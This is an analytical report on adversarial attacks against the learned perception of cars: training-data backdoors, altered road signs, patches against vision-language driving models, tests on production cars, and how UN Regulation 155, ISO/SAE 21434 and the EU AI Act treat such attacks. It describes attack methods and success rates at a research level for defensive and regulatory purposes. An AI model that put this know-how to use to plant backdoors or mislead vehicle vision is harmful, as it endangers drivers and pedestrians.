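Someone who can tamper with the training data can attack a network before it is installed in a car. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the image and then gives the response the attacker trained into it.

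A network with a backdoor will pass verification even on the separate data that AMLAS requires if none of those images contain the trigger. The measured miss rate can be correct for ordinary traffic, but it does not measure how the network behaves when the trigger is present.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites two studies of backdoors in driving models that process both images and language, one on natural-looking reflections and the other on physical triggers. A reflection used as a trigger would be hard to spot in the training images because reflections are common in street scenes. Poisoning the training data requires more access than sticking a poster to a wall, but the carmaker would then deliver the backdoor to every car that receives the software.

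### End-to-end and vision-language models

Attackers can influence the driving of an end-to-end network even if it has no separate sign detector to mislead. *AD²* (2026) tested such networks in a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's movements determine what its camera records next. Disturbing only some of the camera frames made the driving significantly worse. The study concerned interference with the camera signal by sound or electromagnetic waves, which requires different equipment from a printed patch.

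*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to compare patches with digital changes to the images. Patches lowered the performance of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, while digital attacks lowered it substantially. The paper attributes the small effect to the constraints on the patches rather than to general robustness of the planner. This interpretation is sensible, because the failure of one attack does not show that the planner would withstand others.

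Attackers might also target vision-language models, which can describe a traffic scene in words and explain their decisions. A patch might corrupt the description and, through it, the driving decision. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) says it is unclear how robust these models are to physical attacks and proposes a common simulation test for them. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch made for one such model also works on another.

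An attacker may also want to divert a car rather than crash it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) investigates whether a vehicle driving ahead can use patterns on a rear-mounted screen to lead an end-to-end system to a place the attacker chooses, while the victim's driving still looks normal. The physical set-up used a small model car and a phone screen, so it can test whether the patterns still work when a real camera captures them, but not whether a driver would notice the wrong turning.

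### When a missed sign changes nothing

Most experiments on signs count the images in which a detector fails. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether such failures would make a car drive past a stop sign. They filmed altered stop signs outdoors, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and used those rates in a simulation of a car with tracking, planning and control software. The five combinations of attack and detector had overall success rates between 5% and 71%. At 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), none of them made the car run a stop sign.

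The attacks mostly worked at distances that did not matter for braking. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of images, early enough for the car to stop. The tracking software also helped, because it keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it for several frames in a row.

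Wang and colleagues then designed attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide. These attacks made the car run the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, and in every trial for some combinations. The original attacks had therefore failed because they did not account for the driving system's safety margin, and their failure was not evidence that the system was robust.

That margin also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36. One of the original attacks hid the sign in at least 96% of images taken from more than 30 metres away. It never caused a violation with the harder braking, but it caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs with the gentler braking, depending on the tracking software. Attacks on pedestrian detection succeeded more often than attacks on stop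 sign detection. An existing attack with a patterned T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%.

The simulation may have underestimated the effect of the attacks. It deleted detections at random, at the measured rate for each distance, but the SMIRK data showed that real misses tend to cluster. Suppose the detector misses 60% of images and the tracker drops an object after six misses in a row. The chance that six given frames are all misses is 4.7% if misses are independent and 60% if they are completely clustered.

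*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) contrasts these results with the success of the road patch and calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. The two findings are compatible because Sato and colleagues designed their patch around the car's steering, while the designers of the stop-sign attacks considered only the detector.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) put patches on lorries in a driving simulator, took pictures from several viewpoints, and measured how well a detector performed on the pictures. Such a test can compare patches, but it can't show whether a car behind the lorry would brake, even though it uses a driving simulator.

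### From the laboratory to production cars

The best test of transfer claims on production cars gave a very different result from the alarming ones that research often reports. *PHANTOM* (2025), for example, reports that its optical-illusion images mislead many different detectors, and attributes this to all current vision systems extracting features in the same way.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, recreated three published attacks designed to hide signs from recognition systems and tested them on four recent cars from popular American-market brands. They developed each attack on two public networks, then tried it on the stop and speed-limit signs that each car could recognise. Of the 30 resulting combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's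 stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research networks.

Laboratory transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, and one of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest, 18.9%.

The team found part of the explanation by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. They had stored its type and position until they passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign from them must succeed during the whole approach. If an approach has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in each with probability *f*, then

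hiding succeeds with probability *fᵐ*, and faking a sign with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵐ*.

With five stretches and *f* = 50%, this gives 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for faking one. The car's memory therefore makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. For one published method, Wang and colleagues calculated transfer success rates of 12% for hiding and 64% for faking. They based these figures on measurements with research networks and did not test false signs on the four cars.

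However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth car did not store signs in this way and still resisted all six attacks. The formula also treats the stretches as independent. If a pattern works throughout half of all approaches and not at all in the others, it hides the sign half the time, whereas the formula gives 3%. The tests on real cars look more like this all-or-nothing case, since every combination had either three successes or none.

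The success rate on the road may differ from 6.7% for three other reasons. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), covering 50 metres in about 22 seconds. At 35 mph this would take about 3 seconds, so the cars had about seven times as long to detect the sign. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. Finally, the team counted an attack as successful if the sign was missing from the driver's display, which is closer to real use than a detector's output but doesn't test whether the car brakes.

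### Why some attacks worked on production systems

Several experiments did mislead commercial products, including one of these four cars:

| Experiment | System | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Tesla Autopilot | Car steered into the oncoming lane |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | One commercial sign reader | Altered signs misread |
| Nassi and colleagues | Tesla Model X and Mobileye 630 | Car braked or stopped for images; Mobileye gave false notifications |
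| *bAdvertisement* | Mobileye 630 PRO | Advertisement read as a traffic sign |
| Wang and colleagues | One of four production cars | Stop sign missing from the display |

People who consider the threat serious can point out that these were finished products and that some of the cars changed speed or direction. Sceptics can reply that each success involved only one or two systems, some now many years old, and that researchers are more likely to publish attacks that worked. Wang and colleagues' study is unusual in reporting so many failures. The list therefore shows that attacks on production systems are possible, but not what share of cars are vulnerable.

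In three of the five cases, the attackers made the system react to something that was not there, such as a pedestrian, a sign or a lane. This fits the calculation above, in which a false object has to be detected only once, while a hidden one must stay hidden. Unnecessary braking may therefore be a more realistic danger than a missed stop sign. Developers cannot simply require more evidence before the car brakes, because it would then react later to real pedestrians.

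### What a success rate says about risk

The number of crashes per kilometre that an attack causes is a product:

crashes per km = *e* · *s* · *m* · *h*.

Here *e* is the number of times per kilometre that a car meets the attack, *s* is the share of those encounters in which the car's driving changes dangerously, *m* is the share that the driver fails to correct, and *h* is the share of the uncorrected cases that end in a crash. Experiments on detectors measure only a step before the change in driving, so they do not give *s*. Closed-loop tests come much closer to measuring it. The experiments with drivers give some idea of *m*, but the errors in them were not caused by attacks.

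Nobody has a good figure for *e*. In 2019, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the Tencent report. This is some evidence that such attacks were rare, although it comes from the manufacturer. It is weaker evidence about phantom attacks, because a projected image leaves no trace at the scene and a driver may mistake the braking for an ordinary fault.

Attackers also choose their methods, so an average success rate over many methods can be a poor measure of the risk to a particular car. The 6.7% is an average over 30 combinations, but two of the attacks worked every time on the stop-sign recognition of one car. An attacker could discover this in advance by renting the same model, and other cars with the same software probably share the weakness until the manufacturer changes it. It is also wrong to apply the near-100% success rate of the road patch to Tesla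 or BMW, since Sato and colleagues tested only openpilot.

A high success rate in a closed-loop test is good evidence that a function has a weakness under the stated conditions, and developers should fix it whether or not cybersecurity rules require them to. A success rate of zero is weaker evidence that the function is safe. The success rate of the stop-sign attacks rose from 0% to about 70% once Wang and colleagues took the car's braking distance into account, with no change to the car's software.

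## Cybersecurity audits and the learned components they cover

UN Regulation 155 is the main rule in Europe that might oblige carmakers to look for the weaknesses that attack experiments can reveal in a neural network. Under it, authorities audit how carmakers handle cyber risk. Most of the regulation deals with attackers who break into computers, so it is hard to apply to altered road signs, which involve no break-in.

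### The Jeep and Regulation 155

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of an unmodified Jeep and interfered with its transmission, steering and brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), written by representatives of the EU states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The case made car hacking a practical concern for regulators because no part of the Jeep had failed and many other cars had the same flaw.

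Regulation 155 followed in 2021. The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires a carmaker to first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the company processes for finding, assessing and treating cyber risks. These processes must cover development, production and the period until the last car of the type is off the road, as well as risks from suppliers. The certificate is valid for at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

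The carmaker can then apply for approval of a vehicle type. To get it, the carmaker has to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the car against the risks it finds, and test the protection. The authority checks the documents and tests a car to verify that the documented measures are in place. It tests only a sample of these measures, concentrating on risks that the carmaker's assessment rated as high.

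Annex 5 lists threats that every carmaker must consider, including dishonest staff with access to the maker's servers, tampered updates, infected USB sticks, and malicious messages on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. Further tables match the threats with mitigations. The carmaker must also consider "any other relevant risk", and must find another mitigation if the listed one is not relevant or sufficient. These two requirements matter for learned components because the list does not mention neural networks, training data or road signs.

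After approval, the carmaker must keep looking for attacks, including in data from cars on the road. At least once a year, it must report to the authority what it has found and whether its protection still works. It is unclear how long these duties can continue. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked UNECE's working party in May 2026 what legal basis such duties have once production has ended, and what happens if the manufacturer has ceased operations.

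The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the cybersecurity vendor VicOne. If a carmaker could not develop a vehicle type under a certified system and first obtained its approval before 1 July 2024, it only has to show that it adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The same applies to later extensions of that approval.

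### What the auditors do

Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) describes the audit procedure in Italy. For the company certificate, a commission of two or three people spends up to six days on the documents, five on preparation and five at the carmaker's premises. The commission scores each item 0, 1 or 2. The carmaker passes with an average of at least 1.7 and no zeros, so up to 30% of the items can score 1. For the vehicle type, a second team has up to three days for the documents, three for an on-site assessment and two for repeating tests on a vehicle.

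Under a procedure Italy issued in July 2022, the cybersecurity expert on each team needs a degree in engineering or architecture, five years in a technical service, and at least 40 hours of training on Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The listed qualifications do not include knowledge of machine learning. Italy planned to revise the procedure as it gained experience, so current practice may differ.

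An audit like this can establish that a carmaker has the staff, records and procedures to find a vulnerability and get a fix to its cars. It can also catch a carmaker that has skipped a listed threat. However, passing the audit is weak evidence that the protection would withstand a capable attacker, because two days are enough to repeat some tests but hardly enough to search for new weaknesses. The evidence is even weaker for a learned component. If the risk assessment has no entry for altered signs, there is no documented measure to verify, and the examiners have little reason to test the camera with one.

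One authority can also certify the company while another approves the car. In May 2026, five countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, proposed requiring one authority to do both so that it can assess the company and the car together. A British comment on an earlier draft warned of "huge consequences" for carmakers that deal with several authorities.

### A threat analysis for speed signs

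Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation. In its threat analysis and risk assessment, engineers name an asset and describe the damage if someone compromised it. They work out how an attacker could do this, rate how feasible the attack is and how bad the harm would be, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. Then they decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

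Suppose a Level 2 car reads speed signs with a camera and adjusts its speed to match. In the damage scenario, the car is passing a school at 30 km/h when it takes the limit to be 80 km/h, speeds up and hits a child. The impact is therefore rated "severe", the highest grade.

The standard lets companies choose how to rate feasibility. One of its example methods adds up points for the effort an attack takes. A total of up to 13 points is rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For severe harm, an example matrix turns these ratings into risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The points below are plausible judgements for an imaginary car, and another analyst might choose different ones.

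| Step | Forged message | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The speed-limit message from the camera unit to the speed controller | The car's reading of the speed limit |
| Attack path | Break into the entertainment unit by mobile connection, reach the CAN bus, send "limit 80" in the camera's name | Print a published pattern and stick it on the 30 sign |
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
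| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Inside knowledge | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited, by radio: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Feasibility | 23 points, low | 5 points, high |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 |
| Treatment | Separate the networks and authenticate messages | Cross-check the sign, limit the car's response, retrain the network |

The forged message has a well-understood treatment. A gateway blocks traffic from the entertainment unit to the driving network, and the camera unit adds to each message a code computed with a secret key. The speed controller rejects any message whose code is wrong. An attacker must then get past the gateway and obtain the key, which might take more than six months (19 points), several experts (8) and confidential knowledge (7). The total of 34 points reduces attack feasibility to very low and the risk value to 2. Testers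 can check the treatment directly by sending a forged message and seeing whether the controller rejects it.

### Where the scheme strains

The same measures do not protect against the altered sign, because altering it breaches no access control. The camera records the light that reaches it, and the network runs with its proper weights but outputs the wrong speed limit. The camera unit then adds a valid code to that output, so the controller accepts it.

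The sign's feasibility is also harder to rate than it looks in the table. The points measure the attacker's effort, and 5 points is right only if a published pattern works on this car. Most of the published patterns that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars did not work. If the attacker has to rent a car of the same model and develop a new pattern for it, six months (17), an expert (6) and easy access (1) make 24 points, so feasibility is low and the risk value is 3. Without tests on the car, an analyst could defend a risk value of either 3 or 5. The value could also rise from 3 to 5 as soon as somebody publishes a pattern that works.

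This choice also affects the approval, because the authority concentrates its tests on risks that the carmaker has rated as high. If a carmaker assumes that published patterns won't work on its cars, anyone else is less likely to check that assumption.

The calculation also omits the number of cars at risk. In the table, the altered sign ranks above the forged message, but a sign affects only the cars that pass it. A flaw that attackers can exploit by radio may affect every car of the model at once, as the size of the Jeep recall suggests.

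Finally, a neural network is harder to repair than ordinary software, where patching a bug stops the attack that relied on it, because the network has no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can add altered signs to the training data, which tends to help against similar patterns, but an attacker can then design a new pattern for the retrained network. Developers must also validate the network again after each retraining.

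Measures outside the network are more promising. For example, the software could block an increase to 80 km/h on a street that the car's map lists as 30 km/h, or ask the driver to confirm a large increase. It would be safer to apply such a rule only to increases, because wrongly ignoring a higher limit delays the driver a little, whereas wrongly ignoring a lower one at roadworks may get somebody hurt. But an attacker could still put up a false 30 sign on a motorway and make the car slow down in front of a lorry. The analyst should not simply rely on the driver either. At 2 m/s², the car takes about seven seconds to go from 30 to 80 km/h, which is plenty of time for an attentive driver but possibly not enough for one who trusts the car.

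### Does an altered sign fall under the regulation?

UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but its definition of a threat is much wider and includes any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A sticker on a sign could therefore count as a threat, although a carmaker could argue that it does not threaten any electronic component.

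Several entries in Annex 5 come close to the attacks on learned components. The table compares them with the mitigations that the annex lists.

| Threat in Annex 5 | How it might apply | Listed mitigation | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1: spoofed messages, for example from other vehicles or satellites | A sign also gives the car information | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | No, a sign carries no signature |
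| 6.1: information from an untrusted source | Anyone can alter a sign | The same | No |
| 16.3: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | The camera is a sensor | Security controls on systems with remote access | No |
| 32.1: manipulation of the information a sensor collects | The pattern misleads the camera | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | No, the attacker needs no access |
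| 12.3: software manipulated before an update | Poisoned data corrupt the network's weights | Secure update procedures | No, the carmaker itself signs the corrupted version |
| 27.1: hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | A supplier delivers a network with a backdoor | Good practice in development | Only if it includes checks for backdoors |

Entry 32.1 is the best argument for including altered signs. Its example is a magnet held near a sensor at the gearbox. The sensor correctly measures a magnetic field that misrepresents what the gearbox is doing, much as a camera correctly records a misleading sign. UNECE's regulation therefore covers more than break-ins through software. However, the magnet attack requires physical access to the car, and for this entry the table of mitigations mentions only added hardware.

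The NIS Cooperation Group is certain that the regulation applies, but it overstates how clear the text is. It says that the threat catalogue "explicitly" includes manipulated and spoofed sensor inputs, and that carmakers must show at approval that they detect, prevent and monitor such attacks. It also says the rules include a threat analysis covering "manipulation of sensors and perception data", a phrase that does not appear in the regulation.

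Industry has had reason to prefer a narrower reading of the spoofing entries. In May 2022, SAE International's expert proposed clarifying how the regulation treats the authentication of satellite positioning signals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). In January 2023, he raised the concern that the annex could restrict designs, depending on how authorities interpret it, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). UNECE then revised its explanations and examples of spoofing, effective 5 January 2024. If authentication was contentious even for radio signals, an authority can hardly demand it for road signs.

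On balance, altered signs fall within the regulation, because "any other relevant risk" is open-ended and published experiments have made this risk well known. An authority that agrees could refuse approval to a carmaker that left them out. But the regulation sets no minimum level of robustness for a network. The carmaker proposes what it considers a proportionate mitigation and the authority decides whether to accept it, so two authorities could reasonably reach different decisions about the same network.

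UNECE may not soon settle how cybersecurity audits should treat learned components. The April 2026 minutes of its cybersecurity task force list vehicles built in several stages, separately approved units and the remote operation of automated vehicles, but nothing specific to learned components. UNECE's forum for vehicle rules has also discussed a separate document on AI. In an exchange reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a participant asked whether the forum wanted such a document and what status it should have.

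### Poisoned data and suppliers

The regulation covers poisoned training data more clearly than altered road signs. The carmaker's processes must cover development and suppliers, and a network with a planted backdoor is software "engineered to enable an attack". However, the backdoor is hard to find. Secure updates protect the network while it is being sent to the car, but they cannot reveal that someone tampered with the training data months earlier.

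The NIS Cooperation Group identified 107 risks and ranked 14 of them highest, with "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood. Two of the 14 directly concern learned components. In one, an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how a driving system behaves. In the other, a hostile state interferes with the system's training so that it misbehaves abroad in particular situations or on command. The rankings are based on expert judgement, not incident counts. The Group knows of no recorded attack aimed directly at a car's onboard AI, but adds that such an attack would be hard to prove, because an altered sign, for example, might leave only an ordinary log entry such as "limit 80 recognised".

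The Group considers adversarial techniques covered by the approval rules, provided that carmakers and authorities apply the rules properly. It is much less confident about suppliers under pressure from a foreign government, because a supplier has legitimate access and can bypass many of the controls. The carmaker also checks the content of its own updates, which offers little protection if the carmaker is itself under pressure. The Group therefore recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers. In February 2026 it published the assessment alongside a general guide to such measures, the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026). Both documents are advisory. Choosing suppliers carefully may make deliberate poisoning less likely, but a trusted supplier can still unknowingly buy poisoned data.

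### What ENISA and the JRC recommended in 2021

Five years earlier, a report by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, had proposed more direct checks. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, illustrated the problem with a sticker-like pattern that made a network read a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Another alteration made the network report more than 100 signs in a scene with two. They recommended that carmakers:

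- validate models and data throughout their life, including checks for poisoning and for inputs altered to mislead the model;
- extend security policies to everyone in the supply chain, including providers of pre-trained models;
- build AI into their existing security processes from the design stage;
- prepare for incidents, for instance with simulated exercises;
- put automotive, machine-learning and cybersecurity experts on the same team.

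Regulation 155 covers part of this list by requiring carmakers to keep their risk assessments current, manage suppliers and respond to attacks. It does not explicitly require them to validate training data or test a network against adversarial examples. The Italian audit teams also lack one of the three kinds of expert that Dede and colleagues wanted to bring together. An auditor without that knowledge can confirm that a robustness test exists but may struggle to judge how demanding it is.

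The more recent ISO/TS 5083 discusses the overlap between cybersecurity and the safety of automated driving. It focuses on higher levels of automation, so makers of Level 2 systems have to adapt it. Ullrich and colleagues found in 2024 that automotive standards for AI safety lagged behind general AI standards in covering data and the full life cycle of a system.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names these attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attackers and, where appropriate, requires developers to take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. A camera network that helps steer a car might seem to be clearly a high-risk system.

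Yet Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. Lawmakers left cars largely to the existing approval system so that manufacturers would not face two sets of checks on the same product. The Act amends the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules, a wording that leaves it considerable freedom. The amendment to the General Safety Regulation concerns rules for automated vehicles, which include Level 3 but not Level 2. For Level 2, the Commission would take the requirements into account in later acts under the general approval regulation, (EU) 2018/858.

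The NIS Cooperation Group gave 2 August 2027 as the date for full implementation of the EU AI Act's provisions on vehicle approval. It wrote this before the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay matters less for cars than for products that the Act regulates directly, because carmakers are waiting for vehicle rules that apply Article 15, and neither date is a deadline for writing those rules.

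The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products in general, but it excludes vehicles under the General Safety Regulation on the grounds that Regulation 155 already covers them. Software that a supplier sells separately for use in cars can fall under the Act, unless it counts as a spare part.

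## How security measures and software updates affect a learned driving function

Protecting a driving function against attackers also changes how it drives. An authentication code takes time to compute, a network retrained to resist altered signs may recognize ordinary signs less accurately, and a monitor that detects a possible attack may shut down a working steering unit. Developers therefore have to test the function again with the protection in place. They also have to retest it every few weeks for software updates, which deliver both security patches and retrained networks.

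### The time that authentication takes

At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres each second, so an extra delay of 50 milliseconds between camera and brakes adds 1.8 metres of travel. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² and would have stopped just short of a stationary lorry. With the delay it reaches the lorry with 1.8 metres of braking still to do, and hits it at

√(2 × 8 × 1.8) ≈ 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h.

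Authenticating a single control message takes much less than 50 milliseconds. On a CAN bus running at 500 kbit/s, a full message of eight data bytes occupies the line for about a quarter of a millisecond. A common profile from AUTOSAR, the industry partnership for shared vehicle software, adds 32 bits: a 24-bit authentication code and 8 bits of a counter, which stops attackers from replaying old messages. If these bits don't fit in the message, the sender has to transmit a second one. In *vatiCAN*, Nürnberger and Rossow (2016) reported a latency of less than 4 milliseconds for a prototype that authenticates critical CAN messages. A car at 130 km/h travels about 14 centimetres in 4 milliseconds. Five such steps in a row would add up to 20 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 72 centimetres.

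The extra messages can cause longer delays when the bus is busy. If critical messages take up 40% of its capacity and each needs an extra message of the same length, together they take up 80%. CAN sends the most urgent message first, so the others sometimes wait much longer than average. Engineers therefore need to measure the worst delay under full load as well as the typical one.

Camera images are far larger. An image of 8 million pixels with 12 bits each contains 96 million bits, which a cryptographic unit that handles 10 billion bits a second takes 9.6 milliseconds to process. If the camera encrypts the complete image before sending it and the computer decrypts the complete image before using it, the delay is about 19 milliseconds, during which the car travels about 70 centimetres. Encrypting the image line by line avoids most of this delay. But if one authentication code covers the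 whole image, the computer still can't check the image until the last line arrives.

Delay also affects steering, where the controller continually corrects small errors. If the car sways from side to side once a second, a 50-millisecond delay puts each correction 18 degrees late in the cycle, which makes overshooting more likely. Engineers can retune a conventional controller for a constant delay. Developers may have to retrain an end-to-end network, because it learned from recordings with a particular interval between image and steering command. A varying delay is harder to compensate for in either design.

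Shorter authentication codes save time but are easier to guess. A random guess at a 24-bit code has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of success, so an attacker who sends 100 guesses a second needs nearly two days on average to get one message accepted. That is adequate for a steering command that a genuine message replaces a hundredth of a second later. Authentication can also block genuine messages. If two units have different counter values after a restart, the brake controller may reject real braking commands, which is the same harm an attacker might have intended.

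### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

The usual way to make a network resist adversarial examples is to train it on them. For every training image *x* with the correct label *y*, an algorithm searches for the small alteration *δ* that causes the largest error *L*. The training then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce that error:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), with every |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*.

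Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) measured this drawback in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs, and let the attacker change each brightness value by about 3% of the full range.

| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
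| Training on attacked images | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Robust training raised errors on ordinary images from 4.8% to 12.7%. Later work has narrowed this gap by using far more training data and computing power. Errors caused by an attacker matter more than others, because the attacker picks the place where a mistake does most damage. If all errors counted equally, robust training would reduce the total only if attackers had altered more than about 16% of all images, a share no road comes close to. These percentages don't carry over to a pedestrian detector, which has to find small objects in large scenes, so a carmaker would have to measure the increase in errors on its own task.

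An input filter removes fine patterns from the image before it reaches the network, for instance by blurring or compressing it. This can also remove the detail needed to detect distant people. A person 1.7 metres tall appears about 20 pixels tall at 85 metres through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the detector needs 20 pixels and the filter halves the effective resolution, it can't detect the person beyond about 42 metres, which is less than the 64 metres a car travelling at 100 km/h needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

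SMIRK's monitor is the same general kind of filter as one meant to stop attackers, though it was not designed for that purpose. It added nine missed pedestrians for every false detection it removed. This was hardly visible in the overall accuracy, because the share of correct detections fell by less than two percentage points.

Filters can also give a false impression of security. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recently published defences and found that seven worked mainly by making it harder for the attacker's algorithm to find an effective alteration. With improved algorithms, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. A developer who accepts lower ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness should therefore test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, because otherwise the car may lose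 range on every drive for very little added robustness.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Developers can instead leave the driving network unchanged and add a detector that checks images for signs of an attack. At 30 images a second, a camera delivers 108,000 images an hour. A detector that raises one false alarm per million images will raise one about every nine hours with one camera, or about every 70 minutes with eight.

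If 70,000 drivers, roughly the number using Tesla's system in Europe by September, each drove for an hour a day with such a detector on one camera, they would get about 7,600 false alarms a day in total.

Suppose a car encounters a real attack once in 100,000 hours of driving, and its detector recognises 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one in a million attack-free images. In those 100,000 hours, the detector would check about 10.8 billion images and raise about 10,800 false alarms and one real one, so almost every alarm would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in 10.8 billion images. To show that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 32 billion attack-free images without an alarm, or 300,000 hours of recording.

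Requiring three suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm would eliminate nearly all isolated false alarms. It delays the alarm by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres. But reflections and unusual lorries stay in view for a while, so false alarms tend to come in runs, as SMIRK's misses did. If they come in runs of 30, the same rate per image produces one run every 278 hours, and waiting for three images eliminates none of them.

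Attackers can also adapt. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and got past all of them by designing attacks with the detector in mind. An attacker might even want to set off the detector. If the car brakes whenever it suspects an altered sign, a crude alteration may be enough to stop it on a motorway, even if the sign is still read correctly.

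### Isolating a unit that is still steering

If an office security team suspects that a computer is infected, they can disconnect the computer from the network and investigate afterwards, but doing the same in a car could disconnect the computer that is steering.

A car enters a motorway bend with a radius *R* of 900 metres at 130 km/h. If the steering torque disappears and the wheels straighten, the car departs from its lane's path by *d*²/(2*R*) after travelling a distance *d*. After about one second it is 0.735 metres off the path, enough to leave the lane in the road-patch experiment by Sato and colleagues. After 2.5 seconds it is 4.5 metres off, more than the width of a lane.

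Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose the detector on the steering unit raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, and one sudden isolation in 1,000 ends in a crash. False alarms then cause one crash every 10 million hours. Suppose also that a real attack on the unit occurs once in 10 million hours and would cause a crash half the time. Immediate isolation then prevents at most one crash every 20 million hours, so it causes at least twice as many crashes as it prevents. If the car can keep steering by other means during isolation, and only one false alarm in 100,000 ends in a crash, isolation could prevent up to 50 times as many crashes as it causes.

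These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real attack rate. The rate could also jump from almost zero to thousands of cars within hours if someone finds a flaw that can be exploited by radio. A sensible policy might therefore be to respond cautiously to an isolated alarm and much more firmly when many cars report the same one.

At Level 2, the car can warn the driver and hand back the steering, but it should reduce its assistance gradually because a driver without hands on the wheel needs time to reach for it. The software could first block lane changes and increase the gap to the car in front. At Level 3, the car has to keep steering through the transition period and any stop that follows, so it can stop using a suspect steering computer only if another one can take over.

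Carmakers usually provide a second computer in case the first one breaks, but that doesn't necessarily help against an attacker. If the computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if they run the same software, an attacker can use one exploit to disable both at the same time.

### Analysing safety and security together

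If safety and security were analysed separately, the safety team would list the faults that could stop the steering, and the security team would list the attacks and record "isolate the steering computer" as a countermeasure. Both teams might miss that isolating the computer in a bend causes the same loss of steering as a fault.

*An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (Young and Leveson, 2014) describes a way to avoid this. The analysis starts with the losses that matter, such as a death, and works back to the control actions that could lead to them. An action can be dangerous if the system performs it, fails to perform it, performs it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. The analysts look for causes only after this, and they treat accidental and deliberate ones alike.

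For lane keeping in a bend, engineers might begin with the failure "steering torque stops while the car still needs it". The causes would include a loss of power, a neural network that no longer recognises the lane markings, an attacker who floods the bus with messages, and security software that isolates the steering computer. In all four cases, some means of steering must remain available until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. Security engineers can then choose measures that meet this requirement, such as restricting which messages the suspect computer may send while a backup takes control.

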